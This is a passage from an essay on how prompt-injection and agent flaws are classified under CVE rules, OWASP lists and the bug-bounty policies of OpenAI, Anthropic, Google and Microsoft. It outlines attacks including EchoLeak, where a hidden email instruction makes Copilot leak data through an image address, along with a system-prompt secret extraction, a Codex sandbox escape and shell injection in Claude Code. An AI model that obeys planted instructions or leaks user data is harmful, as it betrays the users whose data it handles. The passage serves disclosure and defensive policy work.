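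In the second example, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its system prompt, and a user gets it to reveal the token. MITRE's first fix adds an instruction never to reveal it, after which the page calls the risk "significantly mitigated". That overstates the protection, since models have often followed attacks despite a warning in the system message. The page's other suggestion, keeping secrets out of the prompt, is much more reliable.

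The software security foundation OWASP classifies risks to a whole application, whether or not anything is broken. Its 2025 list for language model applications includes Excessive Agency, which covers tools an agent doesn't need, permissions its tools don't need, and actions it can take without human approval. OWASP's list for agentic applications, published in December 2025, has separate entries for hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges. Full access to a developer's machine can therefore be a serious risk under OWASP's lists without qualifying for the CVE catalogue.

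### When an injection gets a number

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how an injection can qualify for a CVE. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed that an email could make Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. The attack began when the user asked Copilot a question related to the email. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material, followed the instructions hidden in the email, and put confidential text into the address of an image. The browser sent that text out when it loaded the image.

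Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 and fixed the problem on its own servers. Copilot's susceptibility to the email was the usual design weakness, but the attack also got past filters that Microsoft had built to keep data from leaving through links and images. An outsider could read data that the product should have kept inside the organisation, which is a loss of confidentiality regardless of how the model caused it.

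Vendors of other products have made the same decision. GCVE's *CWE 1427*, a database page listing records under that entry, includes CVE-2024-3303 in the code-hosting platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator who runs GitLab on her own server can therefore tell whether she has to update, even if she has no view on whether prompt injection is solvable.

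GCVE also has a record for Eclipse Theia, an open-source platform for building code editors. Before version 1.71.0, a malicious repository could include prompt template files that replaced the AI's system instructions when someone opened the workspace. Combined with other features, this could leak data or run commands. The record lists two causes, CWE-1427 and CWE-829 (inclusion of functionality from an untrusted source). CWE-829 is more informative because Theia itself loaded the untrusted file as system instructions, which have the highest authority in the conversation.

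An attack can have more causes than CVE numbers. CVE Numbering Authorities should assign separate numbers to vulnerabilities that a vendor can fix independently, but only one to conditions that depend on each other, and only one if they can't tell whether the vulnerabilities are independent. The six links in the attack on the Claude Code GitHub Action therefore don't necessarily need six CVE numbers. An analyst who uses the number of CVEs to count causes will miss some, including every cause that was a choice someone was permitted to make.

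### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept

OpenAI has separate rules for public vulnerability records and for rewards. Its CVE policy, published on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025), says it generally assigns CVE numbers to exploitable and important flaws in software it distributes. It generally doesn't assign them to problems on its servers, and never to misconfigurations. The CVE policy also excludes jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden content from a model), hallucinations and policy bypasses. OpenAI doesn't list prompt injection among these exclusions.

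By this standard, a ChatGPT flaw similar to EchoLeak would probably get no CVE, since it would be on OpenAI's servers. Microsoft assigned EchoLeak a CVE even though customers had no update to install. The CVE catalogue therefore can't show whose assistant leaks more often, because one vendor may record a flaw that another would fix without an entry.

Researchers can still be paid for such a finding. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bug bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse even if they aren't security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information. SecurityWeek describes the programme as rewarding reports of "design or implementation issues leading to material harm", so a researcher doesn't have to show that any code broke a rule. OpenAI had previously told researchers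 not to submit model issues through its bounty platform and said it wouldn't pay for them.

A hijack qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. The threshold spares OpenAI from paying for lucky single runs, but it excludes attacks that are dangerous in bulk. If an injected email succeeds 2% of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 emails is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

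Anthropic limits its bug bounty to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with model content and responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for them. An injection that leads to a theft is hard to classify under this rule, because the model's response carries out the theft. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Rehberger got Claude's code interpreter to upload a user's data to his own Anthropic account. According to TechRadar, Anthropic now treats such vulnerabilities as reportable.

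The table compares these rules. For Google and Microsoft, it lists decisions in particular cases, which show what each company has accepted but not what it would refuse.

| Rules or decisions | Forged call | Injection, no other boundary crossed | Injection that leaks data or runs code | Harm under a permissive setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE Program, rules of August 2026 | Yes, if it breaks a security policy | Usually no | Yes | No, if the user chose it and its effect is well known; insecure defaults can count |
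| OpenAI, CVE policy, November 2025 | Yes, in distributed software | Probably no | In distributed software; generally not on servers | No, if it is a misconfiguration |
| OpenAI, safety bounty, March 2026 | Unknown; unauthorised access belongs to the security bounty | No | Yes, if it works at least half the time | Unknown |
| Anthropic, bug bounty, date unknown | Probably, as a fault in code | Unknown | Yes for stolen user data, according to TechRadar | Unknown |
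| Google, decision on ADK, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, decisions on Copilot, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

Forged calls cause the least disagreement, because a faulty check looks like the software bugs that security teams have always handled. Injections that do damage are also mostly accepted, though sometimes only for a reward. Permissive settings have the most cells marked unknown and cause the bitterest arguments.

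### No vulnerability, no reward, no fix

When a vendor closes a report, it may mean that the product has no vulnerability, that the bounty program doesn't pay for this kind of report, or that no fix is coming. These decisions are independent, but a researcher often receives them as a single refusal.

An exchange about Codex shows the confusion. In February, the Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability research programme at the security company TrendAI, reported a flaw in Codex to OpenAI. *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes how the flaw let JavaScript in a malicious repository escape Codex's sandbox and run with the user's access. On 6 April OpenAI said it could reproduce the behaviour, but a week later it rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty.

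The researchers replied that they weren't asking for money and wanted to know when a fix would come. OpenAI answered that the vulnerability was not in the default Codex product surface. The Zero Day Initiative published on 28 April and advised people to restrict their use of the product, the only mitigation it could suggest.

This account comes from one side, but OpenAI did not deny the flaw in either of its reported answers. OpenAI can reasonably decline to pay a bounty for a flaw in a feature outside the default product, and the flaw may affect few people. But users who turn on an optional sandboxed feature have not agreed to let anything escape the sandbox. The CVE Program's exclusion for settings covers changes whose effects are documented or commonly understood, and a sandbox escape hardly fits that description.

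Google refused to fix the plugin flaw in Gemini CLI but didn't deny that the flaw was real. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should assign CVE numbers even to flaws in products that no longer receive fixes, with a tag showing that the product is unsupported. Cursor, in contrast to Google, changed the behaviour Manifold had reported and then closed the report as having no security impact.

Three CVEs for Claude Code, numbered 2026-35020 to 2026-35022, involve a dispute over the first of these questions. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a critical blog post, Francesco Cipollone of Phoenix Security confirmed three places where Claude Code pasted text into a shell command without neutralising special characters. Anthropic closed two of the three reports as informational. The author finds this absurd because the mistake is one of the best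 known in software.

According to Vulners, a vulnerability database, the CNA rejected CVE-2026-35022 because the help text for Claude Code's non-interactive mode explicitly warns people to use it only in trusted directories, so the behaviour is intended. NVD's *CVE-2026-35021 Detail* labels another CVE "Disputed". That one concerns file paths that could inject commands into the function that opens a text editor.

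Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. Pasting unchecked text into a shell is a weakness in the CWE sense wherever the text comes from, but it becomes a vulnerability only if someone can use it to gain access they didn't already have. If the text comes from a directory whose programs the user has agreed to run, the attacker may gain nothing. Whether the rejection is justified therefore depends on how well the user understood the warning. A developer who reads the help text before typing the command has been warned, but someone who copies the command from an example into an automated job may never have opened the help text.

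### Who is responsible for an approved risk?

People who run agents on their own machines sometimes need to give them broad access, and a vendor can't make that access safe without taking it away. A CVE for Claude Code's `bypassPermissions` mode would describe the mode working as its name suggests. Administrators use CVE records to decide what to update, and they would have no update to install for this one. Anthropic writes in its Claude Code documentation that "Claude Code only has the permissions you grant it" and that users are responsible for reviewing commands before they approve them.

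On this view, a researcher should name the promise that the product broke. It isn't enough to report that Claude Code deleted files in `bypassPermissions` mode. The report should add that a deny rule covered the command, because Anthropic says that deny rules apply in every mode. With that detail, a programmer can reproduce the fault, fix it and test the fix. Anthropic's sentence about permissions is also a promise, and a harness breaks it by writing to a file that wasn't named in its dialog.

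Vendors write the promises their own products are judged against, so a company that documents few limits has few to break, and it can add a warning after the first awkward report. The CVE Program partly remedies this by including implicit policies, which lets a CNA consider what users could reasonably expect. But when the vendor is the CNA for its own product, it makes that judgment first.

A vendor's refusal to assign a number isn't final. If the flaw is already public and the vendor declines, or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide for itself whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If the Root decides it is, it must arrange for another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours. The process is slower for a researcher who has kept the flaw confidential, because she must open a dispute if the vendor says there is no vulnerability. The rules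 give her some reason to publish early, although OpenAI and other vendors ask her to wait while they work on a fix.

Vendors also choose the defaults, and most people keep them. The CVE Program reflects this by distinguishing defaults from deliberate changes, but it still counts a click as a deliberate choice. Making users responsible for reviewing commands relies on people who, given Anthropic's own findings on approval fatigue, mostly don't review them.

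Regardless of who was at fault, the strongest reason for disclosure is that Cursor's users needed to act on the vulnerability and assess their risk. CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign it a CVE ID if people outside the vendor need to do either. A silent fix protects users who update, but a developer who opened a hostile repository the week before the fix doesn't learn that its commands may have run, so she has no reason to change her passwords. The same is true if the update is automatic or the vendor fixes the flaw on its own servers.

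A vendor that disagrees with the report could still give her enough information to act by publishing a release note that describes the old behaviour, the affected versions and the new check. If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort, the CVE Program advises it to assign a number anyway, so that people can at least discuss the problem under a common name.

A CVE record can stay disputed indefinitely. At the CVE Board's meeting in October 2025, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final rulings. Others preferred to keep both positions on the record and let users decide how to respond. The second approach works for a developer protecting a secrets file only if the record clearly lists the settings and versions that expose it.
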